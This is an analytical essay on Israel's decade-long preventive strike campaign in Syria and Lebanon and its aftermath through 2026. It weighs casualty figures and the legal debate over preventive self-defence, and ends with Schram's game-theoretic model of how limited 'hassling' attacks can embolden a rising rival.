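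Israeli leaders nearly ordered widespread strikes on Iran that same night. President Biden urged Netanyahu to treat the successful defence as a victory, and Israel waited until 19 April to respond. The Jerusalem Post wrote that without such good air defences Israel might have lost more people than on 7 October. The two countries avoided a full war that month mainly because Iran's attack failed, and Israel could not have been sure it would fail when it bombed the compound.

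### From one war to the next

Israel then moved from limited exchanges with Hezbollah to a full offensive in Lebanon in September 2024. On 21 September it destroyed 400 rocket launchers within hours, according to Ynet's *Hezbollah rebuilds for next war with Israel*. Hezbollah never fired more than 230 rockets in a day. On 1 October, days after Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel in its second direct attack. Israel bombed Iranian air defences and missile plants later that month. A ceasefire in Lebanon began on 27 November.

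Assad fell on 8 December, when Hezbollah was too weak to help him. Over the next few days Israel bombed the aircraft, warships, missiles and air defences his army had left behind, so that the rebels who had overthrown him could not use them.

Israel had not attempted preventive action on this scale during the campaign. Syria's new rulers had not attacked Israel, and their intentions were unknown. Once the Syrian state had collapsed, Israel could destroy much of the country's heavy weaponry in days with almost no risk of return fire. The loss of Syria's air defences probably also made it easier for Israeli aircraft to reach Iran.

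Israel attacked Iran in force on 13 June 2025. In the first few hours it used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets and killed Iran's three most senior military officers, including Salami, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Israel killed the successor to one of the others four days after he took up the post. It lost no manned aircraft in 12 days. By the military's count, reported in JNS's *IDF struck nearly 21,000 times across seven theaters in 2025*, Israel carried out about 1,500 strikes on 900 targets in Iran and killed 30 senior officials and 11 nuclear scientists. Hezbollah stayed out of the war.

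Israel deliberately spared Iran's political leaders in the 2025 war, but on 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran together and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hezbollah opened fire on the night of 1–2 March and said it was avenging him. Israel replied with air strikes across Lebanon and a ground operation in the south. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) cites Lebanese government figures of at least 2,489 people killed in Lebanon by 23 April. By Israel's count, Hezbollah's attacks had killed two civilians in Israel by 26 April, and 16 Israeli soldiers had died in Lebanon.

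A ceasefire on 7 April stopped the fighting with Iran, but the parties disagreed about whether it covered Lebanon. The next day Israeli strikes there killed more than 300 people. A separate truce between Israel and Lebanon followed on 16 April. Relations between Iran and the United States were still dangerous in early September, when Naharnet reported that Iran was threatening greater force if the United States launched more attacks.

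### Did the campaign cause the wars or prepare Israel to win them?

Critics of the campaign can argue that ten years of strikes wore down the restraint of Iran and Hezbollah and led Israel to expect impunity. Its defenders can argue that the events of October 2023 led to the wars, and that by then the campaign had prepared Israel to win.

There is little evidence that the campaign wore down Iran's and Hezbollah's restraint. If Iran had been running out of patience, its responses should have grown before October 2023, but the worst clashes in Syria came in 2018. Hezbollah opened fire in 2023 because of Gaza. Analysts did warn that Iran might lose patience, including INSS in 2022 and Julien Barnes-Dacey of the European Council on Foreign Relations after the consulate strike. Iran's attack seemed to confirm these warnings, but a new kind of strike had provoked it, so it can't be used to judge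 how much the earlier strikes contributed.

There is better evidence that Israel had come to expect impunity. Its planners knew that killing Zahedi was a serious step but still based their forecast on Iran's past behavior. The Jerusalem Post argues that Israel made the same error when it failed to foresee the Hamas attack. Hamas had stayed out of two rounds of fighting in 2022 and 2023, leaving a smaller group to face Israel alone, and Israeli intelligence concluded that Hamas would keep avoiding a big war.

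The defenders are right about the timing. Iran had never attacked Israel from its own territory in more than ten years of strikes, and it first did so six months into the Gaza war. But when Mousavi was killed in December 2023, the war was already more than two months old, and Iran still held back. Something about the consulate strike itself must have mattered too, whether its location or the number of generals it killed.

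Their claim about preparation is plausible but hard to verify. All Israel News reports that many Israeli observers attribute both the quick defeat of Hezbollah and the failure in Gaza to Israel's decision to spend most of its resources on the north. But Israel could have spied on Hezbollah for ten years without bombing Syria, and the exploding pagers had no obvious connection with the air strikes. The campaign helped most clearly by giving Israel practice. Israeli crews had flown hundreds of missions against defended targets, and the intelligence services had learned to find small, moving targets quickly. This experience was useful in June 2025, when Israeli drones hunted missile launchers in western Iran.

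Three kinds of record would help to settle the argument:

- **Iranian deliberations** after the killings of December 2023 and April 2024. If Iran's leaders talked mostly about the accumulated dead, the campaign had worn them down. If they talked mostly about the compound, it had not.
- **Israeli forecasts** before each major strike since 2013. Forecasts that grew more confident with every unanswered attack would point to the campaign. A sudden change after October 2023 would point to the war.
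- **The target lists** of 2024 and 2025, with the source of each entry. They would show how much Israel had learned from the strikes and how much from ordinary spying.

None of these is public, apart from the little that reporting on the consulate revealed about Israeli forecasts. From what is known, the campaign was partly responsible for the timing of Iran's first direct attack, but had very little to do with the decisions of Hamas or Hezbollah in October 2023.

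How much the campaign contributed to the war of June 2025 is harder to judge. Israel went to war over Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and might have done so without the campaign. But the exchanges of 2024 had ended the long habit of avoiding direct attacks, and Israel had learned from them that it could withstand an Iranian barrage. Without that experience, the Israeli government would probably have found the decision harder.

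### Open strikes in Lebanon

Before October 2023, Hezbollah's threat to retaliate had, with few exceptions, kept Israel from bombing Lebanon. After the ceasefire of November 2024, Israel bombed it routinely. Nohra and Daaboul (2025), in *The Israeli–Lebanese Ceasefire*, found that the agreement prevented an immediate return to large-scale war in its first year but did not bring lasting calm. They describe repeated air and drone strikes, targeted killings and occasional ground incursions.

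A ceasefire was in force in Lebanon in 2025, but the Israeli military says it attacked 950 targets there that year, including 210 weapons sites. During the campaign, Israel's published totals were 240 to 320 targets a year on the lower counts, mostly in Syria. The military may not have counted targets in the same way, but the pace seems to have at least tripled.

Israel had also stopped taking care to avoid killing Hezbollah's men. By one estimate, its strikes in Syria had killed as few as 16 of them in seven years. The Israeli military says it killed 380 "terrorists" in Lebanon in 2025 alone. It also accused Hezbollah of 1,920 ceasefire violations that year, but its published summary doesn't separate attacks from other violations, such as moving weapons.

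Israel could drop both the secrecy and the warnings because open war, not the earlier campaign, had left Hezbollah unable to retaliate effectively.

Even this pace did not stop Hezbollah from recovering. Before the war of 2026, Ynet described the group as rebuilding "almost unhindered" and concluded that "strategically, little has changed". Hezbollah had lost about 70% of its drones, and Israel had destroyed five drone factories in June 2025, but the group was still producing drones in large numbers. Ynet said it preferred small attack drones that fit in a crate and need no runway.

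Hezbollah put up with 15 months of these strikes without returning to open war, then went to war within two days of the attack on Iran. Anyone who judged its intentions by its response to routine strikes would have made the same mistake Israel made about Iran in April 2024.

The truce of April 2026 formally allowed part of the practice. According to the American statement, Israel kept the right to act in self-defence "at any time, against planned, imminent, or ongoing attacks", but promised not to carry out any other offensive operations in Lebanon. Hezbollah was not a party to the truce.

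The strikes continued in August, when Israel bombed southern Lebanon over an alleged ceasefire breach by Hezbollah. Direct talks between Israel and Lebanon in Rome ended as a result, according to *Israeli army strikes southern Lebanon in response to alleged ceasefire breach* (Prentis, 2026). In early September, Lebanese state media reported 11 people killed in one night. The army said it was responding to two explosive drones and had also hit men moving weapons, according to *Israeli army says will continue to 'remove threats' from Hezbollah* (Naharnet, 2026). The army was looking into claims that some of the victims were uninvolved.

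On 19 November Israel struck a site at Janta, in the Beqaa valley, where Hezbollah had once made missiles. The military said that Hezbollah members had recently returned to the site, so the air force had bombed its entrances "in order to prevent its restoration" (Kempinski, 2026, *First time in over a year*). It added that it remained committed to the ceasefire.

The strike on the disused factory was plainly preventive, and Israel announced it the same evening. It is hard to fit into the April wording, since a disused factory is not a planned attack unless "planned" covers anything Hezbollah might one day build. Other strikes fit more easily. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF strikes Hezbollah rockets, launchers at Radwan Force camp in Lebanon* reports an attack on weapons that, according to the military, Hezbollah intended to use against Israelis. Arab News' *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon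 as drones fly over Beirut* (2026) reports that Israel carried out two more strikes in the south on 30 November, which Lebanese media called another breach of the ceasefire.

### Syria in late 2026

Israel also stayed in Syria after Assad fell, this time with ground troops. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes Israeli positions beyond both the ceasefire line and the buffer zone that the two countries agreed in 1974, and hundreds of incursions since December 2024. One of the bloodiest, a raid with air strikes on the town of Beit Jinn on 28 November 2025, reportedly killed at least 13 people, including two children, according to Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

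By October 2026 the Israeli presence in Syria looked more like an occupation than a bombing campaign. Claudio Cordone, the UN's deputy envoy for Syria, told the Security Council about daily operations that included construction work, checkpoints, searches and arrests. Israel was reportedly still holding 49 people (Gungor, 2026, *UN calls on Israel to abide by 1974 Disengagement Agreement*).

Prensa Latina's *Siria denuncia más de mil ataques israelíes desde 2024* (2026) reports that Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said in November that Israel had carried out more than 1,000 air strikes since December 2024. The total presumably includes the first days after Assad's fall, so it can't be read as a steady rate. Arab News' *345 Israeli violations documented in Southern Syria during November* (2026) gives a more recent figure, but "violations" can mean anything from an air strike to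 a patrol.

Syria's new government has mostly chosen not to fight back. "We are avoiding getting into confrontations," its president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, said in a July interview, reported in Al-Monitor's *Syria president tells Al Jazeera his country seeks security deal with Israel* (2026). Al-Shaibani repeated in November that Syria wanted a security agreement and was ready to revive the one from 1974. Israel was also reconsidering its hard line by August, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel recalibrates Syria policy, explores path to security deal* (2026), but it was still bombing.

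On 14 August, Mossad chief Roman Gofman spoke by phone with Syrian foreign minister al-Shaibani about Turkey's military presence in Syria. Days later, Israel bombed a Syrian air base. Arab News' *Mossad chief, Syrian foreign minister discussed Turkish military deployments before strikes* (2026) calls the conversation one of the highest-level contacts yet between the two governments. Israel had begun bombing Syria in 2013 to keep weapons from Hezbollah, and by 2026 it was also worried about Turkey, a member of NATO.

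The original problem of weapons reaching Hezbollah through Syria had meanwhile become smaller. In June 2026 Cordone told the Security Council that Syrian security forces had reportedly blocked attempts to send rockets into Lebanon and had launched operations against smugglers, according to The National's *Israel is main obstacle to stability in Syria, Damascus's UN envoy says* (2026). Israel had spent a decade trying to close that route with airstrikes. Al-Shaibani warned in November that continued Israeli attacks were making it harder for his government to keep order in the rest of the country. If he is right, Israel is weakening the forces that now intercept Hezbollah's weapons.

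## Who paid for the campaign, and was it lawful?

Most of the people killed were fighters and soldiers in Syria. Israel killed few Syrian civilians before October 2023 by the standards of the Syrian civil war, though the rate rose afterwards. It also delayed aid by bombing the airports of Damascus and Aleppo. The legal arguments against the strikes on weapons shipments are stronger than those for them, although Israel has seldom offered a defence that anyone could examine.

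### Deaths in Syria

Airwars, which monitors the harm that air forces do to civilians, published the first comprehensive count of civilian deaths in *Israeli strikes on Gaza in May* (2021). The report compares Israel's bombing of Gaza that year with its strikes in Syria. The Jerusalem Post adds Airwars' estimate for fighters and soldiers. ABC News' *Israel intensified airstrikes on Iran-linked targets in Syria* and Shafaq News' *Post-Assad Syria* (2025) give later figures from the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights.

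| Period | Israeli attacks | Fighters and soldiers killed | Civilians killed | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to October 2021 | several hundred | at least 631 | 14 to 40 | Airwars |
| October 2023 to September 2024 | 76 air strikes | 287 | 27 | Syrian Observatory |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | 813 air strikes | 76 deaths in all | included in the 76 | Syrian Observatory |

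By Airwars' figures, Israel killed one civilian for every 16 to 45 fighters. The group estimates that Russia probably killed at least 4,096 civilians in Syria and the American-led coalition at least 5,724, mostly by bombing cities.

Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, attributed Israel's low number of civilian casualties more to where it dropped its bombs than to their precision. In Deir ez-Zor, a largely rural province on the Iraqi border, 23 strikes killed between 253 and 334 fighters, and researchers found no local claims of civilian harm. About 45% of the civilian casualties were in Damascus. Airwars works remotely and relies on local media and official statements, so it would miss unreported deaths, and a death is more likely to go unreported in the desert than in the capital.

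After October 2023 the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights counted one dead civilian for about every 11 fighters. The two groups may classify the dead differently, but 27 civilian deaths in eleven months is a much higher rate than at most 40 in almost nine years. Even the raid on the missile factory at Masyaf seems to have killed bystanders. The Observatory's *In an infinite toll* gives an early count of 18 dead in strikes around the town, including four civilians.

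The bombing after Assad's fall killed few people for its size, probably because his soldiers had abandoned many of the bases. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported in June 2026 that the Observatory had counted 79 deaths in 18 months.

### The airports

On 10 June 2022 an Israeli strike made the main runway at Damascus airport unusable. The airport closed and humanitarian work stopped for two weeks, according to a UN commission of inquiry cited by the Associated Press. Another strike that September put Aleppo airport out of use for days, LatestLY reports. Israel hit Aleppo airport again in early 2023, the year of a devastating earthquake in the region. The commission's chairman singled out this attack because aid passed through the airport, according to Arab News' *UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria documents failure to protect country's civilians* (2023).

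The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* on Syria (2024) lists at least 22 reported Israeli strikes between 10 October and the end of 2023. The strikes temporarily closed both airports and halted the UN's humanitarian flights. At the time, 12.9 million Syrians, more than half the population, did not have enough to eat. The commission doesn't estimate how many of them went without aid because of the closures, so the casualty figures leave out this harm, which may have affected far more civilians than the bombs did.

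### The burden on Israel

The main burden on Israel was the constant demand on its pilots, aircraft and intelligence services. In early 2022 The Jerusalem Post described crews crossing borders almost every week, and sometimes more than once a week, to gather intelligence or drop bombs.

They also met much more resistance. Until 2015 Syrian forces had fired only five surface-to-air missiles at Israeli jets, and by early 2022 they had fired more than 1,200 others. Part of the increase came from the growing number of strikes, but Syria also fired more missiles per attack. Most sources count only eight attacks in 2013 and 2014, or less than one missile per attack. Norkin's 408 missions account for most of the later period, so the rate had risen to as many as three per mission.

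Crews had to plan for the missiles on every strike, although the missiles seldom hit anything and the F-16 that crashed in 2018 was a rare loss. From about 2021 the crews faced new Iranian air defences in Syria as well as Russian ones. The intelligence work was just as demanding, since Israel had to pick out a single truck in a convoy and watch the Masyaf site for years.

### Missiles that missed

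Syria's missiles also endangered civilians. Airwars' *Gaza and Syria* (2021) suggests that some of the civilian harm associated with Israeli strikes may have come from Syrian missiles that missed their targets and hit homes. Syria fired those missiles only in response to Israeli attacks.

Aircraft in the area were at risk too, as the loss of the Russian Il-20 showed. Any airliner flying through the same barrage would have been in similar danger.

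### The deaths at Kfar Rumman

Lebanon suffered little from the campaign before October 2023. Most of Lebanon's losses came in the open wars that followed, but preventive strikes have also killed civilians there. Israeli aircraft struck the southern village of Kfar Rumman early on 7 September 2026. Lebanese state media reported 11 dead, including two infants, according to Naharnet's *Israeli strikes kill 11 including infants in Kfar Rumman* (2026).

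The health ministry later put the toll at 12. It said one strike killed 11 people in a building, including two children and four women, and the other hit a car and killed a paramedic (Mantash, 2026, *Israeli airstrikes on a village in southern Lebanon kill 12 people*). "Are there missiles here?" asked Saleh Medlej, a resident, in front of the ruined building.

The Israeli military cited two Hezbollah drone attacks and a militant moving weapons to the village, and said it had taken steps to limit harm to bystanders, according to *Nine reported killed in southern Lebanon as IDF retaliates* (Ben Kimon and Ben Ari, 2026). Israel's foreign ministry accused Hezbollah that day of placing command centres in civilian areas.

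The laws of war allow some strikes that kill civilians, but the expected deaths must be in proportion to the military gain. Whether this strike met that rule depends on what the man was carrying and what the army knew about the people nearby. Most of the legal dispute over the campaign is about a separate question, whether Israel had a right to use force at all.

### When does self-defence begin?

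The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other's territory or political independence. Oona Hathaway, a law professor, sets out the exceptions in Just Security's *Recent Israeli Strikes on Syria*, published in January 2018. A state may use force if the Security Council authorises it, in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", or against a target in a country whose government consents. Israel had neither the Council's authorisation nor Syria's consent, so under these rules its only possible justification was self-defence.

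Many lawyers accept that a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked. *A More Secure World*, a UN panel's report of 2004, allowed pre-emptive action against an imminent attack but not preventive action against a more distant one. The panel argued that a state with good evidence of a distant threat should take it to the Security Council, because there would still be time to try something else. Israel could reply that the Council would never have agreed to help it, given Russia's veto.

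Charles Dunlap, a retired American general, defended the campaign in Just Security's *On Israeli Airstrikes in Syria* in 2017. He argued that a warehouse in Damascus might be the last "clear opportunity to act", because Hezbollah hides its weapons among homes in Lebanon, where Israel could destroy them only at great risk to civilians. He took this test from principles that the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem published in 2012, and that Britain, the United States and Australia have adopted. They allow a government to consider, among other things, whether it will have a later chance to stop an attack with less harm. Louis René Beres had also argued in 2013 that the strikes were self-defence, and blamed Syria for letting its territory be used to arm Hezbollah.

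Kevin Jon Heller replied in Opinio Juris' *Charlie Dunlap's Defence of Israel's Attacks on Hezbollah in Syria* (2017) that weapons in a place that is hard to bomb are not necessarily about to be fired. Hezbollah had often attacked Israel, but not every time it had the means. Heller agreed with Dunlap that a country should be able to act earlier if it could not lawfully defend itself once an attack was imminent, but only against an attack that was more than hypothetical. Hathaway added that Bethlehem's own principles make force a last resort against an actual or imminent attack. A missile that might reach Lebanon and might one day be fired was too remote a threat to qualify.

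Heller and Hathaway have the better argument about the years before October 2023. Hezbollah kept most of its arsenal in storage for 17 years after the 2006 war, so acquiring a missile was poor evidence that it was about to use one. Israel's care to avoid harming civilians also counts against a claim of urgency. "With the Iranians you can afford to wait for the right time," Amos Guiora, a former Israeli military lawyer, told Airwars. Waiting probably saved lives, but if Israel could wait for weeks, it was not facing an imminent attack.

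Some strikes are easier to defend. In Just Security's *Questions on Legality of Israeli Strikes in Iraq and Lebanon*, Craig Martin judged Israel's attacks in those two countries in the summer of 2019 unlawful. But he distinguished them from the strike near Damascus that August, which Israel said had stopped drones in the last stages of preparation. If Israel was right about the drones, that strike was pre-emptive.

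Israel's legal case also improved once Hezbollah opened fire in October 2023. Heller had conceded to a reader in 2017 that whether an attack was imminent would not matter if the two sides were already fighting intensely enough. After October 2023, rockets trucked to Hezbollah were supplies for a war already under way. Ben Saul, a UN expert on human rights and counterterrorism, took a narrower view of self-defence. In The New Arab's *Israeli strikes on Syria 'completely lawless', UN experts say*, he condemned "many, many hundreds of preventative attacks" over the years and said Israel could claim it against Hezbollah in Syria only if the group was attacking from there.

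The bombing of Assad's abandoned arsenal divided lawyers again. In *Israel's Actions in Syria and the Outer Limits of Self-Defence* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Nicholas Tsagourias agreed that it was preventive but thought the danger of chemical weapons reaching Israel's enemies could justify it. His argument depends on the chance of a catastrophe, so it gives little support for bombing ordinary rockets or warships. He also warned that governments that act on such risks may fall into "the trap of permanent anticipation".

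### Was Israel already at war?

Some of Israel's defenders avoid the problem of imminence by arguing that its war with Syria never ended. On this view, a state needs a legal reason to start fighting but not a new one for every strike. The two countries first fought in 1948 and have since agreed only to ceasefires.

Cohen (2025) writes in *Jus ad Bellum Applicability During 'Ongoing Armed Conflicts'* that Israel has officially made this argument only about Gaza, in reports from 2009, 2015 and 2023. (*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when states may use force.) Commentators have extended the argument to Syria and Lebanon. Cohen rejects it, partly because no other state has claimed such a right. In 1951 Egypt cited its state of war with Israel to justify restricting shipping in the Suez Canal, but most of the states in the Security Council debate, including Israel, rejected that justification.

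Hathaway points out that the argument would give Syria the same right to bomb Israel. Asaf Lubin, in a 2017 article for Just Security, also doubted its factual basis, since Israel's last sustained fighting had been with Syria in 1974 and in Lebanon in 2006. Tsagourias doesn't accept the argument either, but thinks lawyers should take it seriously because Israel may use it. If the argument were right, any two countries without a peace treaty could lawfully bomb each other indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with the UN Charter's purpose of preventing war.

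### What silence does to the law

Israel seldom had to defend these positions. Lubin counted at least 17 Israeli strikes in Syria by the spring of 2017 and found that legal commentators had almost entirely ignored them, although they had written extensively about a single American attack on a Syrian air base that April. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *The Legality of Israeli Airstrikes in Syria* found no public justification for the vast majority of Israel's strikes.

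The UN Charter requires a state that acts in self-defence to report it to the Security Council. Hathaway wrote that Israel had not done so for its strikes in Syria. Lawfare's *A Call for Article 51 Letters* explains that the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* that failing to report can weaken a claim of self-defence. Failing to report does not prove that a strike was unlawful, though, because many states report inconsistently. Israel did write to the Council in December 2024, after its troops entered the buffer zone in Syria.

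Silence also affects how the law develops. Part of international law is custom, which grows when states act, claim a right to do so, and other states accept the claim. Dunlap thought the lack of protest outside Russia and Syria might mean that most states accepted the strikes. Heller answered that Israel had claimed no right, so other governments had nothing to accept or reject. The 120 states of the Non-Aligned Movement had repeatedly denounced self-defence against attacks that have not yet happened.

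Israel's two reactor raids show why the campaign's lawfulness is hard to settle. Israel openly justified bombing Osiraq in 1981 as self-defence, and the Security Council unanimously condemned it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*. When Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007, it said nothing, and the reaction was mild. Tsagourias sees the mild reaction as a sign that opinion was changing. Heller, in Opinio Juris' *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (2018), thinks governments kept quiet because Israel did. Heller's explanation fits the Non-Aligned Movement's objections better.

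Dunlap defends the secrecy, arguing that covert action can avoid needless confrontations. But Hathaway argues that unacknowledged strikes weaken the ban on force, even if they set no formal precedent. They also leave the families of dead civilians without an official account to challenge. When The Jerusalem Post asked about the deaths in Syria that Airwars had counted, the Israeli army replied that it "does not respond to foreign reports".

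By staying silent about its strikes, Israel avoided a legal argument it might have lost, but as a result hundreds of strikes have done little to establish a right to bomb weapons shipments. To establish that right, Israel would have had to claim the strikes openly and give other governments a chance to object.

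## Was the campaign deterrence or prevention, and can such a campaign backfire?

The campaign was mainly prevention. Israel destroyed weapons, but Iran kept sending more. Deterrence played a part too, because fear of a bigger war helped stop Israel's enemies from hitting back. Such a campaign can backfire, at least in theory. The political scientist Peter Schram has shown that getting better at limited attacks may lead a state's opponent to arm faster and may even make war more likely. Other models suggest that limited attacks help keep the peace.

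### The case for each label

A strike on a weapons convoy works as prevention whatever Iran thinks about it, but it works as deterrence only if Iran then decides to send fewer weapons. Iran changed its methods but kept sending weapons. Israel flew 408 missions in five years, and most of them would have been unnecessary if the threat of further strikes had deterred Iran.

Shelah and Valensi describe the campaign's main defined objective as weakening the enemy's capabilities. Shapira (2022), in *The Dominance of Prevention in Israeli Strategic Culture*, calls the campaign "operational prevention" and the raids on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors "strategic prevention", because the reactors seemed to threaten Israel's existence. According to Shapira, both rest on the assumption that an enemy with advanced weapons will be more inclined to use them and harder to deter. That assumption is a reason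 to destroy such weapons before the enemy receives them.

Israel's raids of the 1950s were a response to killings by infiltrators from Jordan and Egypt. Moshe Dayan, then chief of staff, gave their aim as "punishment and deterrence", according to Shelah and Valensi. He wanted Arab villages and armies to conclude that killing Israelis would bring them too much harm. Such a raid could succeed without destroying any weapons. In the campaign between the wars, by contrast, Israel warned Hezbollah's men in Syria, which suggests that it wasn't trying to punish them.

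The campaign could still be called deterrence, since showing an opponent that an act will fail is one form of deterrence, and Iran did give up some routes and some kinds of shipment. Eisenkot went further and called the campaign "one of the main factors" in the long quiet on Israel's northern border, but that quiet began in 2006, more than six years before the first strike.

Some critics think the campaign weakened Israel's deterrence. Shelah and Valensi report the argument that Israel kept so carefully to its red lines, especially with Hezbollah, that its enemies concluded it was afraid of war. A Hoover Institution article similarly argues that Israeli leaders talked about deterrence while being deterred themselves, and that bombing Syria only drew attention to Israel's unwillingness to stop Hezbollah and Hamas from arming in Lebanon and Gaza.

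*The Fly on the Elephant's Back* (Ortal 2022) best explains how deterrence and prevention were related in the campaign. Eran Ortal, a brigadier general who ran an Israeli army research centre, argues that Israel was free to carry out the strikes because its enemies expected to lose a full war. On this view, deterrence made the campaign possible rather than resulting from it. Ortal was worried because senior officers had begun to treat the campaign as an alternative to preparing for war. If they moved too much money into it, they would weaken the threat of full war that protected it.

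The strikes were prevention, and deterrence limited the response to them. Since 2023 Israel has relied even less on influencing its enemies' decisions. Brown (2026) writes in *Israel's Forever Wars* that its strategy no longer focuses on deterrence and diplomacy.

The distinction between deterrence and prevention matters in practice, including for MAIM, whose proposers present it as deterrence. A state seldom has to carry out a threat that works, but it has to keep up prevention for as long as the other side keeps trying.

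### Schram's model of hassling

A state whose power is growing can offer its rival a fair deal today, but it cannot guarantee that it won't demand more later. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) treats preventive war as a result of such unreliable promises, and distinguishes it from pre-emptive attack, which results from the advantage of striking first.

Schram uses "hassling" to mean limited force that degrades a rival's growing power without a full war. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) models it as a game between two states dividing a prize worth 1. The rising state first chooses how much to invest in future strength, for example in a reactor or a missile plant. Its rival sees the investment and can accept it, hassle the rising state or go to war at once. If there is no war, the rival offers the rising state a share of the prize, and the rising state either takes it or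 fights.

The model uses these quantities:

- *ρ* is the rising state's chance of winning a war today.
- *t* is how much its investment would add to that chance.
- *h* is how much hassling takes away again.
- *F* is the rival's hassling ability. Hassling by *h* costs *h*²/*F*, so a higher *F* makes it cheaper.
- *ωA* and *ωD* are the costs of war to the rising state and to its rival.

After the investment and the hassling, the rising state's chance of winning is *ρ* + *t* − *h*. The cost of hassling grows with the square of *h*, so doubling the hassling quadruples its cost. This assumption is realistic if the attacker hits the easy targets first.

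The rising state will accept any share that is at least as good as fighting, which would give it *ρ* + *t* − *h* − *ωA*. The rival offers exactly that much and keeps the rest, less the cost of hassling:

1 − (*ρ* + *t* − *h* − *ωA*) − *h*²/*F*

Each small increase in *h* gains the rival the same amount of the prize and costs it 2*h*/*F* times that amount. It should stop when 2*h*/*F* reaches 1, which gives:

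*h* = *F*/2

At that level, hassling gains the rival *F*/2 and costs it *F*/4, so it comes out ahead by *F*/4. Its total payoff is then 1 − *ρ* − *t* + *ωA* + *F*/4. If it went to war at once, it would get 1 − *ρ* − *ωD*. The two payoffs are equal when:

*t* = *ωA* + *ωD* + *F*/4

This is the largest investment the rival will tolerate without going to war. The rising state would like to invest exactly this much, but it doesn't know the rival's *F* precisely. Schram's example is the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Syria knew about the raid on Osiraq but probably didn't know that Israel could disable its air defences with a cyberattack.

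### How better hassling can lead to war

Suppose the rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today (*ρ* = 0.3) and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The rising state thinks its rival has a 20% chance of being a weak hassler and an 80% chance of being a strong one. It can play safe by investing only what a weak hassler would tolerate, or gamble by investing as much as a strong hassler would tolerate, in which case a weak hassler would go to war.

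The table shows what happens when both possible values of *F* double.

| | Before | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| *F* of a weak hassler | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| *F* of a strong hassler | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Safe investment | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| Risky investment | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Rising state's average payoff if it plays safe | 0.335 | 0.27 |
| Rising state's average payoff if it gambles | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| What it chooses | 0.225 | 0.30 |
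| Chance of war | none | 20% |

Before the improvement, gambling would gain the rising state only 0.025 against a strong hassler. Against a weak one, the rising state would get the war payoff of 0.2 instead of a settlement worth 0.375, a loss of 0.175. With an 80% chance of the gain and a 20% chance of the loss, the expected gain is 0.02 and the expected loss is 0.035, so the rising state does not gamble.

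Doubling *F* doubles the possible gain to 0.05, because a strong hassler will now tolerate much more before it goes to war. It also shrinks the possible loss to 0.15, because even a weak hassler now does more damage in peacetime, which leaves the rising state less to lose by fighting. The gamble's expected gain, 0.04, now exceeds its expected loss, 0.03. In what Schram calls "emboldening", the rising state invests more because it expects its rival to bomb the investment instead of starting a war over it.

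The improvement doesn't help the rival either. A strong hassler's payoff falls from 0.625 to 0.60, and a weak hassler's stays at 0.60. Schram calls this a deterrence failure, a term he reserves for cases where no type of rival gains from the improvement and at least one loses.

A strong hassler still does more damage than before, taking away 0.20 of the rising state's added strength instead of 0.10. The added strength that remains falls from 0.125 to 0.10, but the cost of hassling doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. A military that judged itself by how much it destroyed, or by how weak it kept its enemy, would think it was doing better. Kohavi's 90% figure could mislead in the same way, because it leaves out what it cost Israel to stop the weapons.

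Better hassling can also backfire without any risk of war. Suppose that *F* rises to 0.18 for a weak hassler and 0.22 for a strong one, making the two more alike. Uncertainty now gives the rising state less reason to hold back, so it raises its investment from 0.225 to 0.245. It still plays safe, but a strong hassler's payoff falls from 0.625 to 0.61. Schram thinks such predictability encouraged power grabs in the Cold War. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, it could expect the United States to arm rebels rather than threaten nuclear war.

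### Was Saddam Hussein emboldened?

Schram's main example of emboldening is Iraq before the American invasion of 2003. In December 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days in Operation Desert Fox, because Saddam had turned away weapons inspectors. He kept them out afterwards, although he had lost badly to the United States in 1991 and was not building the weapons they were looking for.

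After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had feared Iran would learn from the inspectors how weak Iraq was. He said Iraq could have absorbed another American strike. He may have been lying, but recordings of earlier meetings support his account. In one, an adviser predicted that the Americans would use air strikes "instead of sending troops, based on their horrific experience in Somalia".

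The recordings are good evidence that Saddam's circle expected bombing rather than invasion, but weaker evidence that American skill at bombing caused that expectation. The adviser's reason was the loss of American soldiers in Somalia, which Americans would have remembered even if their bombers had been worse. Schram accepts that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the United States had been less able to rely on air strikes.

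### When better hassling helps

In Schram's results, better hassling doesn't always do harm. If the rising state was already gambling, an improvement can persuade it to play safe. A rival also never loses by improving its hassling in secret, because the rising state can't adjust to something it doesn't know about. But a secret ability can leak, and using it may reveal it. Israel kept silent about its strikes, but Iranian officers could see what it had managed to find and destroy, so its silence did not keep its abilities secret.

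An attacker might also become so good at hassling that the other side gives up. In Schram's hypothetical example, if Israel could reliably wreck its enemies' nuclear programmes at almost no cost, they might not bother to build them. However, some governments will accept almost any hardship to get a bomb. The Pakistani politician Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said in 1965 that his people would "eat grass and leaves" to pay for one. Others may protect their programmes, as Iran did when it moved work underground after sabotage.

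The result most relevant to Israel is that an improvement can't cause a deterrence failure if it also makes the rival better off in a full war. Suppose the doubling of *F* in the worked example also halves the rival's cost of war to 0.05. The rising state now invests 0.25 instead of 0.30, and both types of rival get 0.65, more than either got before. But the rising state still gambles, and a 20% risk of war remains, so the rival is better off because it would do better in the war rather than because it has avoided one.

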